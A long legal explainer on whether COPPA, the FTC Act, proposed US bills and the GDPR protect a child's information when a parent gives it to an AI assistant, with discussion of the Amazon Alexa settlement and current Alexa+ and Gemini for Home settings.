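The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, as published in eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulations, lists eleven kinds of personal information. Ten identify a person or make it possible to reach one. They include a full name, a home address, a phone number, a photograph or voice recording of a child, and a "persistent identifier", such as the number in a browser cookie.

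Those ten categories don't include birthdays or interests such as football and dinosaurs. These can be covered only by the eleventh, which is information about a child or the child's parents that the operator "collects online from the child and combines with an identifier". The U.S. Code (2022) has almost the same wording, so the FTC can't remove either condition by changing its own Rule.

Nearly every assistant has an account or a cookie that can serve as the identifier. If Maya types "I'm nine on 14 March and I love dinosaurs", both facts become personal information as soon as the company stores them with that identifier. The same facts typed by her mother don't meet the other condition, because they didn't come from the child.

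A full name, such as "Maya Brennan", is on COPPA's list of identifiers no matter who types it. But the law's duties apply to collecting personal information from a child, so COPPA still doesn't cover the mother's message.

The Rule lists "hobbies, and extracurricular activities" among the categories of data that a company must describe when a parent asks. Maya's football club fits that description. However, a parent has the right to ask only if their child provided the information.

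### What a covered company must do

Before collecting any data from a child, a covered company must send the parent a notice of what it wants to collect, how it will use the data and who else will receive it. It must also post a fuller notice on its site or app.

The parent must then consent by a method reasonably designed to show that she is the parent. The Rule accepts a signed form, a card transaction, a video call with trained staff, or questions that a 12-year-old in the house couldn't answer. She can also send a photo ID, which the company matches to a picture of her face and then deletes. A company that doesn't share the data may use an email or text message, followed by a second step to confirm consent.

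One exception lets a company take a child's spoken request without consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to respond and deletes it immediately afterwards.

Once the company has the data, the parent can review it, have it deleted and refuse any further use. The company can't demand more data from a child than an activity reasonably requires, and it must keep the data secure. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to FTC staff in 2025. State authorities can also bring cases.

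### Why a parent's information falls outside

FTC staff write in their guide that COPPA does not apply to information about children that a company collects online from parents or other adults. The law covers only information collected from children, including what a child says about parents, friends or anyone else.

In 1999 the FTC said it expected companies to keep confidential any information they obtain from parents while seeking consent or giving parents access to a child's data. If Maya's mother sends her ID to approve an account for Maya, that expectation covers the ID but not the plans for the birthday party.

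The guide gives the views of staff and does not bind the Commission. In August 2025 it still described the 2013 version of the Rule, so a lawyer wouldn't want to rely on it alone. But sources with more legal weight support it. The statute makes it unlawful to collect personal information "from a child" in a way that breaks the regulations, and it has no similar provision about adults.

The Federal Trade Commission (2025) took the same view in the commentary it published with its latest amendments. A company that learns a visitor's age from a source other than a child, such as another platform, is not collecting personal information under the Rule. A consumer group also asked the FTC to cover inferred data about children. The FTC accepted that inferences can be sensitive but concluded that those derived from "sources other than a child" cannot count as personal information under the statute.

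COPPA covers neither the mother's calendar nor an assistant's inference from it that Maya has a speech disorder. The FTC's wording could be read to cover an inference from Maya's own messages, but the FTC doesn't state this explicitly in its commentary.

The Rule's description of its subject as information "from and about children" is weak support for a wider reading. The word "about" does not appear in the prohibition, and the agency has rejected the wider reading even though it would gain power from it.

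### Maya in four situations

| What happens | Does COPPA apply? |
|---|---|
| Her mother types Maya's details into a general assistant | No |
| Her mother connects the family calendar | No, with some doubt about entries that Maya wrote |
| Maya types on her mother's account | Only if the company has actual knowledge that a child is typing |
| Maya uses her own supervised account | Yes, for what the company collects from her |

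In the first situation, the company may have a lot of information about a nine-year-old because users talk about her, but she isn't a user herself.

Calendar entries and emails from the school are nearly as simple, because they come from an adult's account with her permission. The case is less clear if Maya has her own Google account and adds "sleepover at Zoe's" to the shared calendar, because Anthropic would then receive a nine-year-old's words through her mother's connection to Claude. The Rule defines collection as gathering information from a child "by any means", which might seem to include this.

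COPPA probably doesn't apply when an assistant reads a calendar entry that a child created. The record can include the creator's email address, but an address doesn't reveal an age. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending COPPA to companies that knowingly receive children's data from another child-directed service without collecting it directly from that service's users. It dropped the idea in 2025, partly because such companies have no relationship with the parents and couldn't easily ask for their consent. The proposal was mainly about advertising networks, so dropping it doesn't settle the calendar case, but it suggests that the FTC would be reluctant to extend COPPA this far.

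The third situation is the least settled. Suppose the mother told ChatGPT in January that Maya is nine, and in March Maya picks up the tablet and asks about dinosaurs. Neither the statute nor the Rule defines actual knowledge, but Federal Trade Commission staff say an operator must know that a child under 13 "is the person providing personal information". The mother's remark in January is therefore not enough, because she gave Maya's age but didn't say that Maya would be using the account.

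It would be different if the mother had written that Maya would use the account for homework. When the FTC adopted the first Rule in 1999, its examples of actual knowledge included a site learning from a concerned parent that a child is using it.

Suppose Maya types, "It's Maya, I'm nine, what did T. rex eat?" A person who read this would know that she is a child, but perhaps only software reads it, and it is unsettled whether the company then has actual knowledge of her age. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s treatment of "COPPA flags", automated signals that one company sends another to mark data as coming from a child, supports the view that it does. The FTC says that a company receiving a flag has actual knowledge that the user is a child, and presumably no employee looks at each flag.

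However, Maya's sentence is less clear than a flag, which has an agreed meaning. Her sentence is one of billions, and an adult could type it as a joke or while quoting a child. COPPA doesn't require a general service to ask users' ages, and a service that asks in a neutral way may rely on the answer. Here the answer would correctly give the age of Maya's mother rather than Maya's own.

The company's position is weaker if its systems act on what Maya wrote. If ChatGPT saved "the user is nine" in Memory, or an age-estimation tool marked the account as a child's, that record would look a lot like a flag. Once a company determines that a user is under 13, it must give notice and get a parent's consent.

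In the fourth situation, the company can't deny knowing Maya's age, because her mother entered it when she set up the account. COPPA then covers what Maya types, her voice recordings and the identifiers used to track her, but not her mother's own chats with the same company. If Maya asks Gemini why some sounds are hard to say, Google has COPPA duties for that question, but not for a question her mother asks about the same speech problem.

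### The 2025 amendments

In April 2025, the FTC published its first changes to the Rule since 2013, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The changes address several of the problems that household assistants raise, but only for data that comes from a child.

Under the old Rule, companies could already keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary. The amended Rule also bars them from keeping it indefinitely. They must publish a written policy that states why they collect the data, the business need for keeping it and when they will delete it. Some companies asked for exceptions, such as for scores and purchases in online games. The FTC refused, but a company may keep data for a fixed time after the child last used the service if it has a reason and states it.

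As described earlier, Ohai commits to deleting a family's data only after it receives a written request. That would be hard to reconcile with the amended Rule if the data came from Maya, but the Rule doesn't apply because the data comes from her mother.

The retention rule is also looser than it sounds, and the FTC sets no maximum period. The FTC first proposed to forbid keeping data for any "secondary purpose". When an advertising trade group asked whether improving a product counted as one, the FTC replied that a company may collect children's data to improve its service, as long as its notice gives that purpose, the business need and a time for deletion. The FTC then removed the phrase because it had caused confusion. A company could therefore plan to keep Maya's conversations for a few years to improve its product, and the dispute would be over whether that was reasonably necessary.

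A company must now have a written security programme, put a named person in charge of it, and review the risks at least once a year. Before passing children's data to a supplier, the company must get written assurance that the supplier will protect the data. These rules are not specific to AI, but they are aimed at the kind of carelessness that left Bondu's console open.

### Consent for AI training

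The amended Rule also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is "integral" to the service. The Federal Trade Commission explains that a disclosure is integral if it is necessary to provide what the customer asked for. Selling the data is not integral, nor is disclosing it for advertising or to train or develop AI. A company can ask for this consent during sign-up, but the parent must agree through a distinct action, and the company can't trick or pressure the parent into agreeing.

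In COPPA, disclosure means releasing data to someone else, so this rule doesn't cover all AI training on children's data. A company that trains its own model on Maya's chats uses the data without releasing it, so it needs only the ordinary consent, with the training described in its notice.

Suppose a homework app sends Maya's question about volcanoes to another company's model. The app needs no separate consent for this, because it must send the question to get an answer. If the other company also wants to train on the question, the app must ask Maya's mother for separate consent, and Maya can keep using the app if her mother refuses. If the model's developer ran the app itself, it could include training in its general request for consent. Maya's mother might then have to either accept the training or refuse the app.

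This result is odd, because a parent who objects to training probably doesn't care which company does it. It also favours large companies that build their own models over small ones that rent them. A company that trains its own model must still observe the retention limits, which the FTC enforced against one such use of children's data in the Amazon Alexa case on voice recordings.

### Enforcement and the TikTok settlement

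Companies covered by COPPA can face multimillion-dollar settlements. The law firm Davis Polk lists three settlements from 2025. The game developer Cognosphere paid $20 million over allegations that included ignoring what it knew about specific users' ages. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over data collected from children who watched its videos on YouTube. Apitor settled a claim that third-party software in its app had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

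In February 2026 the FTC also said it would not take action against general and mixed-audience services that collect children's data without consent only to check ages, if they meet conditions such as deleting the data afterwards. This could matter for Maya on her mother's tablet, because the more companies check their users' ages, the harder it will be for them to say they didn't know a child was using their assistant.

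In the largest recent case, the Justice Department sued TikTok and its parent company ByteDance in 2024, accusing them of illegally collecting data from children under 13. The department's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026) announced on 21 August that TikTok would pay $300 million at once and another $100 million when a court ended an earlier order against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. The settlement involved no finding that TikTok had broken the law.

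The earlier order dates from 2019, when Musical.ly paid $5.7 million. According to Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, the order required the company to obey COPPA, take down videos made by children under 13, and either destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it. TikTok offered about seventeen times the original penalty to be free of the order. The order's reporting and record-keeping duties run until 2029.

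The Justice Department argued that TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices had changed a great deal since 2024. On 18 September, Judge George Wu indicated that he was inclined to keep the order because he had too little detail to tell whether the changes amounted to a "durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing three days later, he said he wouldn't end it just because the department had asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

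MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) describes the judge's refusal to end the order as a rejection of the whole $400 million deal. However, under the announced terms, only the last $100 million depends on ending the order, so the refusal doesn't necessarily undo the other $300 million.

Every one of these cases is about data that children supplied by playing, watching or posting.

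### What the FTC Act adds

The FTC has an older and broader power under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices regardless of who supplied the data. If OpenAI trained a model directly on calendar records after promising not to, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception, even if a parent had connected the calendar.

The FTC has used this power to protect details about children that parents provided. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading kits. The company had promised not to share customers' information but then rented it to marketers, along with the age range and sex of their children. The FTC also objected that Gateway had applied a weaker privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one. That principle is useful to families now because AI companies often change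 their terms.

The ban on unfair practices can apply even when a company has made no promise. The FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that people can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. For household data, the ban is most promising against careless security, since a parent can't inspect a company's login system. It is harder to use against long retention, because the company could say that nothing had happened to Maya and that her mother could have deleted the chat.

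So the FTC Act mostly holds companies to what they have said. It doesn't require them to tell parents how long they keep a child's timetable, let alone to delete it, and a company that promises very little is harder to hold liable. The penalties are also weaker, because the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first breach of the COPPA Rule but generally not for a first breach of the FTC Act alone. Gateway gave up about $4,600, the amount it had earned from renting the data.

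### Bills in Congress

Congress could change the limit, but its main proposal, COPPA 2.0, would leave it in place. The Senate passed one version on 5 March 2026, and a House version appeared on 22 June as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act. Neither had become law by then. *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act ("COPPA 2.0")* (Zweifel-Keegan and Hales, 2026) compares both versions with the existing statute line by line.

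Both versions would extend the law to teenagers, up to age 16 in the Senate version and 17 in the House version. Both would ban advertising aimed at an individual child based on personal data, and would forbid keeping a child's information longer than reasonably necessary to provide a service "requested by the child or teen". That phrase is written as if the child were the customer. The part of the definition that would cover birthdays and hobbies still refers to information a company collects online from the child or teen.

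A few of the new provisions refer to personal information "of" a child, where the current law uses "from". A court might read "of" more broadly, so that a company with Maya as a user would also have to limit the information about her that it keeps from other sources. But those provisions bind only services that are directed to children or that know a child or teen is using them, so they would not protect a child whose family uses an adults-only app.

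The bill would make the most difference when Maya types on her mother's account. The Senate version covers a company that actually knows a user is a child, or whose knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The House version covers a company that "should have known" a user was a child. Under either test, a company would find it harder to ignore a message that begins "I'm nine".

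Under an exception to the ban on targeted advertising, a company could still direct ads to an adult's profile on a device that adults and children share. For example, Maya's mother could keep seeing ads for dinosaur balloons.

### Whether the limit makes sense

COPPA covers data collected from children because of its purpose. Federal Trade Commission staff describe its primary goal as putting parents in control of what companies collect from young children online. A nine-year-old may tell an app anything, so the law generally requires a parent's consent. A parent who types the information herself already controls what she shares, so requiring her consent would make little sense.

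A law that extended to what adults write about children could also be intrusive. Every email service and notes app would have to work out which adults were writing about children and whether each was the child's parent. A mother might have to show photo ID before she could ask for a reminder about her child's shin pads, and grandparents and coaches couldn't give consent at all.

These are good reasons not to require parental consent for what parents write, but they don't explain why COPPA's other protections shouldn't apply. A parent who types in a timetable knows no more than a child about how long the company will keep it, and she can't check the company's security any better. If Maya tells an assistant about her football club, her mother gets a notice, a published retention period and a legal right to have the information deleted, but if her mother mentions the club herself, she gets only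 what the company's terms offer.

The idea of the parent as gatekeeper also assumes that she decides what to share. That is true of a message she writes, but much less so of a connected calendar. And she isn't the gatekeeper for the other children on the party's guest list. (COPPA handles this poorly even when it applies. If Maya typed the list herself, the company would need consent from Maya's parent and nobody else's.)

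Congress could keep the limit on consent and still require companies to protect any information they knowingly hold about a child under 13, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Companies would object that they can't always tell which data concerns a child. That objection is fair for a general chatbot, where a child's age might appear once in a year of conversations, but much less convincing for an app that gives each child in the family a profile with a date of birth.

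## The Amazon Alexa case on children's voice recordings

In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping what children said to Alexa, its voice assistant, longer than COPPA allows. Amazon settled for $25 million without admitting the allegations, so no court has ruled on whether they were true. The case still shows in detail how a large company stored children's words and what the FTC thought about using them to improve a product.

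### What Amazon kept

When an Amazon Echo speaker hears its wake word, usually "Alexa", the Alexa assistant records the request as an audio file and a written transcript. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed in federal court in Washington state, Alexa kept both forever by default, even if nobody had used the account for years.

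Amazon launched a version of Alexa for children in May 2018. To set it up, a parent created a profile with the child's name, birth date and gender, linked to the parent's own profile. More than 800,000 children under 13 had such a profile. Amazon connected each child's recordings and transcripts to the child's profile, and also stored anything the child asked Alexa to remember.

For about a year, until September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa users' recordings. The FTC alleged that about half of them had no business need for this access and that many didn't work on Alexa products. Bondu, a start-up, gave its whole team similar access to children's chats, but Amazon had a written policy against such access.

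### Deleting the audio but not the words

Suppose Maya had been nine in early 2019 and had told her Echo that she hated speech therapy. Her mother finds the recording in the Alexa app and selects "delete recording". The play button and the text disappear from the app. Amazon has deleted the audio, but it still has the transcript in a separate store and can use it to improve its products. The FTC alleged that Amazon handled deletions this way until mid-2019 and didn't tell parents.

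A transcript is arguably more sensitive than the audio recording, since it takes up almost no space and anyone can search it for a word such as "therapy". The recording also captures how Maya sounds, which in her case is health information too.

Location data had a similar problem. Alexa's phone app collected users' locations, and Amazon kept copies in secondary data stores that deletion requests didn't reach. Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly marked it as fixed that October, and took corrective action in September 2019. It then found more deletion errors on five occasions, the last in early 2022.

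Amazon's failure to delete the data looks at least partly like bad engineering. A large company copies data into many systems, and a delete button works only on the systems that someone has connected to it. But Amazon's employees regularly used the leftover location data to improve Alexa, so the company benefited from the failure, and parents couldn't have found out about it whether or not it was a mistake.

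### Why it mattered who was speaking

COPPA applied because Amazon offered services directed to children, and children spoke to them. Amazon stored transcripts of the recordings with an identifier for each child, so the transcripts counted as personal information, as did the recordings. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings longer than reasonably necessary, failed to delete transcripts when parents asked, and misinformed parents about their right to deletion.

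Now suppose Maya's mother reads the week's timetable aloud to an ordinary Echo in the kitchen, including football on Tuesday and speech therapy on Thursday. Amazon receives the same facts about the same child, probably more accurately than Maya would have given them. COPPA doesn't cover them, because the voice is an adult's. (If she read it to the children's Echo in Maya's bedroom, Amazon would probably have to treat the words as Maya's, because that service is directed to children.)

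The mother still has some protection. Three of the four charges against Amazon relied on the FTC Act, which also covers adults, and part of the settlement covers adults too.

| Under the law and the 2023 settlement | Maya speaks, using her child profile | Her mother speaks, using her own profile |
|---|---|---|
| Does COPPA apply? | Yes | No |
| Must Amazon delete the recording and transcript on request? | Yes | Yes |
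| Must Amazon delete them after 18 months without use? | Yes, unless a parent objects | No |
| May Amazon use them in new models after deletion? | No | No |

### Amazon's reasons for keeping the recordings

Amazon told the government that it kept children's recordings indefinitely to respond to the children's requests, to let parents review the recordings, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC replied that Amazon needed a recording for only a few seconds to respond to a request, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping it forever. The FTC didn't say how long would have been acceptable, or offer evidence about how many old recordings a company needs to improve speech recognition.

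The speech recognition argument has some merit. Children speak differently from adults, so a system trained only on adults would misunderstand them more often, and it would probably misunderstand Maya more than most. The government agreed that the recordings were useful for this purpose, calling them a "valuable data bank". But their usefulness also made the government suspicious, because it gave Amazon a commercial interest in ignoring parents who wanted the data deleted.

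Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching Alexa for children, required parents' consent, and kept recordings until parents deleted them so that parents could see how their children used Alexa. Some parents would be glad to have these recordings, but parents who believed they had deleted them had not chosen to let Amazon keep the transcripts. Amazon's statement described the deletion controls it offered in 2023 and did not address the charge that it had secretly kept transcripts before mid-2019. Amazon did not add an option to delete recordings automatically until September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it.

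The FTC's comments on AI training went further than the charges. The agency advised businesses not to secretly use customers' data, especially data about children, "to feed your algorithms". Samuel Levine, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* that COPPA does not let companies store children's data permanently for any purpose, and "certainly not" to train algorithms.

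The government objected to Amazon keeping children's recordings indefinitely and using transcripts that parents had tried to delete. It never argued for a ban on training with children's data, though Levine's remark could be read that way. In 2025 the FTC accepted product improvement as a reason to collect children's data, within limits. The case therefore supports a narrower rule that wanting to improve a product doesn't justify keeping a child's words forever or overriding a parent's request to delete them.

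### What the order changed

Judge Tana Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* on 19 July 2023. The $25 million penalty comes to about $31 for each child's profile. Amazon's annual revenue was more than $380 billion, so it took in $25 million roughly every 35 minutes.

The order requires Amazon to identify child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months. Amazon must then delete the information it collected from the child within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. The Justice Department described this as deleting the profiles, but the order covers only personal information "collected from a Child", which doesn't clearly include the name and birth date that a parent typed in. Amazon said it would remove the whole profile,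 so the difference may not matter in practice.

The order doesn't limit how long Amazon can keep what children say to Alexa if they continue to use it. If a child asked Alexa for one joke a year, Amazon could keep everything she had ever said to it for as long as her parents' settings allowed. The amended COPPA Rule is stricter on this point.

The order's most important provision for AI bars Amazon from using deleted data to create or improve a "Data Product" once it has processed the deletion. Data Products include any model built with Alexa users' voice or location data or with children's personal information, and anything inferred from such data. Amazon may keep using any Data Product it made before the deletion. (The order appears to cite the wrong paragraph numbers here, but the intention is clear enough.) If Amazon had improved its speech recognition with Maya's transcript in 2019,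 it could keep the improvement.

The FTC had obtained a tougher remedy a year earlier from WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. WW had to destroy any algorithms it had built with data improperly collected from children. This remedy deters companies more because they lose what they gained from the data. It would have been much harder to impose on Alexa, which millions of adults also use, and the softer terms may be what Amazon was willing to sign.

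Amazon must also run a privacy programme for 20 years, but only for location data from the Alexa app. Nothing similar covers children's voices.

### Recordings that last a few seconds

COPPA lets a company record what a child says to a smart speaker without a parent's consent if the company deletes the recording as soon as the speaker has responded. The FTC announced this exception as an enforcement policy in 2017 and wrote it into the COPPA Rule in 2025. Without the exception, a six-year-old who can't spell would need a parent's permission to ask for a song, because a recording of her voice is personal information even if her words reveal nothing about her.

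The exception applies only if the company collects no other personal information with the recording, does not disclose the recording to anyone or use it for another purpose, and explains in its privacy notice what it does with such recordings. If Maya asks a friend's speaker what T. rex ate, the company can turn the audio into text, answer and delete the audio. The exception does not apply if she says "I'm Maya Brennan, remind me about football", because she has given her full name, or if the company keeps the audio to improve speech recognition.

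Since 2025 the Rule has also listed voiceprints, the measurements software uses to recognise a person by their voice, as personal information. A company whose speaker identifies Maya this way therefore can't easily rely on the exception. This affects the newest assistants most, because their makers advertise that they can tell family members apart.

### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Alexa+ is the version of Alexa that Amazon rebuilt around generative AI and launched in 2025. On 28 March 2025, Amazon ended the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting, which had let some Echo speakers process requests without sending the audio to Amazon. The setting worked on only three models, for US customers using English, and less than 0.03% of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek. Amazon said its new AI features relied on processing in the cloud.

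Users can still stop Amazon from storing their recordings. With "Don't save recordings" switched on, the audio goes to Amazon's cloud, and Amazon deletes it after processing the request, according to The Washington Times (2025). But The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) notes that this setting also disables Alexa's personalisation features. Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, is one of the most heavily marketed features of Alexa+, according to an article shared by the newsletter theSkimm. A family that wants Alexa+ to tell a child from a parent may therefore have to let Amazon keep their recordings.

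The 2023 order also covers "any comparable successor or replacement service", which should include Alexa+. But Alexa+ can take in much more than speech. At its launch, Amazon said users could share emails and documents with it and have it add dates to their calendars. Amazon also announced storytelling and question-answering features for children. The order's deletion terms cover voice recordings and their transcripts, location data and information collected from children, so they would not cover a school email that a parent forwards.

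Google's equivalent is Gemini for Home, which is replacing Google Assistant on its speakers and smart displays. It sends a request to Google's servers whenever it hears "Hey Google" or something similar enough to set it off by accident. As of August 2026, Google saved the audio only if a user had separately agreed to that. However, Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* explains that a setting called Home History saves transcripts of requests for 18 months by default, and that Google uses them to train generative AI models. If a user turns Home History off, Google keeps requests for up to 24 hours.

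Google locks Home History off for children below the age of consent, which is 13 in the US. If Maya says "I have football on Tuesday at four", Google keeps the sentence in her account for up to a day and doesn't train on it through Home History. If her mother tells the assistant about Maya's football, Google by default keeps that sentence for 18 months and trains on it. COPPA also treats what a child says differently from what a parent says about the child, and Google's settings probably reflect that.

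The speaker then has to recognise who is talking, using a feature Google calls Voice Match. To set it up, Maya reads a few phrases aloud into a phone. If a child can't read yet, Google suggests that a parent whisper the phrases to them, away from the microphone. If the speaker mistakes Maya for her mother, it presumably saves Maya's question in her mother's history.

Children with supervised accounts can use Gemini for Home, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini for Home Adds Spanish Support and Launches in Mexico*. On the older Google Assistant, a parent can let a shared speaker read out a child's calendar events and reminders, according to Google's instructions. The child can also turn this on or off, and the parent isn't notified. Anyone in the room may then hear about events such as speech therapy. Google also advises parents to remind children not to give Gemini personal information,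 even though a speaker may read out their calendar.

Deletion is still easy to get wrong. If Maya's mother removes Voice Match from one speaker, Google deletes the voice model on that device but not the clips Maya recorded to create it. To delete the clips, she must remove Voice Match from all devices or delete them separately in Maya's account. Parents faced a similar problem with Alexa's transcripts, but Google at least tells them that the clips remain.

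She could also skip Voice Match for Maya. The speaker should then treat Maya as an unidentified guest, and Google says it doesn't train its AI models on guests' recordings or transcripts. Google wouldn't get samples of Maya's voice, but Maya would lose the content filter that always applies to recognised children. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* lets a parent apply the filter to all guests instead, so Maya can get filtered answers about dinosaurs without the speaker identifying her.

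## GDPR: the child's rights when a parent supplies the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, protects the person the information is about, and unlike under COPPA, it makes little difference whether that person supplied it. If Maya's family lived in Dublin, details of her football session would be her personal data whether she, her mother or the coach had typed them in. Using these rights is harder, because Maya is nine and the data is in her mother's account. Enforcement can be difficult too, and the first GDPR fine on a generative AI company failed because of a dispute over which country's regulator was in charge.

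### Why the GDPR covers Maya's data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. "Maya loves dinosaurs" counts, and so does "my daughter has speech therapy on Thursdays", because the company can probably tell from the account whose daughter she is.

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. A private individual can be a controller, and Maya's mother does decide to put a therapy appointment in a calendar. Without an exception, she would have to tell the coach that she was storing his email address and explain his rights.

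The household exemption covers Maya's mother. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, data protection law doesn't apply when an individual keeps data solely to manage personal, family or household affairs, as long as they don't use it for business or make it public. Maya's mother could lose the exemption if she ran a childminding business from the same calendar or posted Maya's timetable on a public blog. In 2020 a Dutch court applied the GDPR to a grandmother who had posted photos of her grandchildren on Facebook and Pinterest against their mother's wishes, and ordered her to take them down. The court applied the law because it couldn't rule out that strangers might see the photos.

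In *Home is where the heart is*, Van de Sloot (2023) traces the exemption to a 1990 European Commission proposal, which gave the example of a personal electronic diary. The Commission thought that private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and that the law shouldn't intrude on home life. A family calendar is much like a diary, but a diary in 1990 stayed on its owner's computer. Maya's calendar is on Google's servers, and parts of it go to OpenAI when her mother asks a question.

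The household exemption covers the mother but not the companies she uses. Under Recital 18, an explanatory note at the start of the GDPR, the regulation still "applies to controllers or processors which provide the means" for household use, as quoted on gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*. A processor is a company that handles data only on someone else's instructions.

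The distinction between controllers and processors could leave nobody owing Maya a controller's duties. When Claude fetches Tuesday's entry and answers a question about it, Anthropic could argue that it is only a processor following the mother's instructions. The mother would then be the sole controller, and she is exempt. Van de Sloot notes that a processor's status is unclear in this situation. The argument fails once a company trains on the chat or has staff review it, because the mother didn't instruct it to do either and the company is pursuing its own interests.

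### Who answers for what a parent types

Companies might also argue that users are the controllers of whatever they type. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority said that language models don't store personal data. It concluded that whoever deploys a chatbot, rather than the model's provider, should handle people's requests about the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

Moerel and Storm point out in *Data subjects as controllers* that if the deployer is a parent at home, the household exemption could free her from any duty to respond, while Hamburg's view would free the provider. Nobody would then have to tell Maya's father what the chats contain. But this follows only if a person chatting at home counts as the deployer. OpenAI both builds the model and runs ChatGPT, so even on Hamburg's reasoning it would probably be responsible for the chats it stores.

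A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, had already rejected this shift of responsibility in May 2024. It wrote that a company offering ChatGPT publicly has to expect that people "will sooner or later input personal data". OpenAI therefore can't escape its duties through a clause that makes users responsible for their inputs, or by arguing that they shouldn't have entered the data. The taskforce based this on the GDPR's principle of fairness, under which a company should not pass the risks of its business on to individuals. In *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, the law firm William Fry reads this as essentially a ban on such clauses.

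The taskforce's conclusions were preliminary and don't bind a court, but they apply well to family data. Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for having permission to share other people's information. In Europe, that clause might give Anthropic grounds for a complaint against Maya's mother, but it wouldn't remove Anthropic's duties towards Maya.

### Finding a legal ground

A company needs one of six legal grounds for each use of personal data, and a further ground if the data is sensitive. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes this requirement from the taskforce. Three of the six grounds could plausibly fit a family calendar.

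The most obvious legal basis is contract, which covers only processing necessary for a contract "to which the data subject is party". Maya's mother entered a contract with OpenAI when she accepted the assistant's terms, so this basis can cover her email address. It doesn't cover Maya's football session because Maya has no contract with OpenAI.

A parent can also consent on a young child's behalf, but the consent must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as it was to give. Famowl's request for consent to a child's profile could meet that standard, but a mother who accepts a chatbot's terms for herself hasn't been asked to consent to the use of Maya's data.

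That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires that the company have a genuine interest, that the use be necessary for it, and that the interests and rights of the person concerned not outweigh it, "in particular where the data subject is a child". This wording gives a child's interests and rights extra weight but doesn't forbid companies from using children's data. Recital 38, which Eurochild's *Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026* (2026) quotes, says that children "may be less aware of the risks" and names marketing and user profiles as uses that call for particular care, neither of which requires the child to be the user.

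| Use of Maya's data | Most likely ground | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "What does Maya need tomorrow?" | Legitimate interests | Little, since Maya benefits |
| Keeping the chat in her mother's history | Legitimate interests | How long the company keeps it |
| Training a model on the reply | Legitimate interests | Maya gains almost nothing, and the company can't easily undo it |
| Choosing ads based on the chat | Consent or legitimate interests | Her mother agreed for herself, not for Maya |
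| Any use of the therapy entry | One of these, plus explicit consent for Maya | Connecting a calendar is probably not explicit consent |

The balance is hardest to judge for training. A company can argue that it filters out personal details, that the mother can opt out, and that one family's timetable has almost no effect on a model. But if one timetable makes so little difference, the company would also lose little by leaving children's details out. Its better reply is that software can't reliably find every child's details in billions of chats. The opt-out counts for less than it would for an adult user, because Maya can't use it herself and her mother may never have thought of it as a choice to make on Maya's behalf.

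### Therapy and religion

A child's football practice and birthday are ordinary personal data, but a speech therapy appointment is health data, and an entry such as "first communion class" points to a religion. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data and data revealing religious beliefs unless one of ten exceptions applies.

Few of the exceptions fit a chatbot. Maya's therapist can rely on the one for health care, but it requires a professional duty of secrecy, which OpenAI doesn't have. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but a private calendar isn't public. Explicit consent is the realistic option, and a parent would have to give it for Maya.

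The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9's prohibition on processing sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it held that the prohibition also covers data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, which could include a recurring appointment at a clinic's address. In 2023 it added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition. A connector that fetches a child's schedule for the entire week could therefore bring all of it under the prohibition.

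A strict reading of these rules would put a chatbot company in breach almost every time a parent asked about a child's fever without first giving formal consent. Few regulators would want that result, and a parent who types the question has come close to consenting. Processing health entries from a connected calendar is harder to excuse, because the parent may have forgotten that a child's therapy appointment was there. A company could largely solve this by asking parents, when they connect a calendar, whether to leave out their children's health appointments.

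### Why the age of consent doesn't settle the matter

The best-known GDPR rule about children is the age of digital consent in Article 8. The standard age is 16, but countries may lower it to as little as 13. Germany and Ireland use 16, France 15 and Belgium 13.

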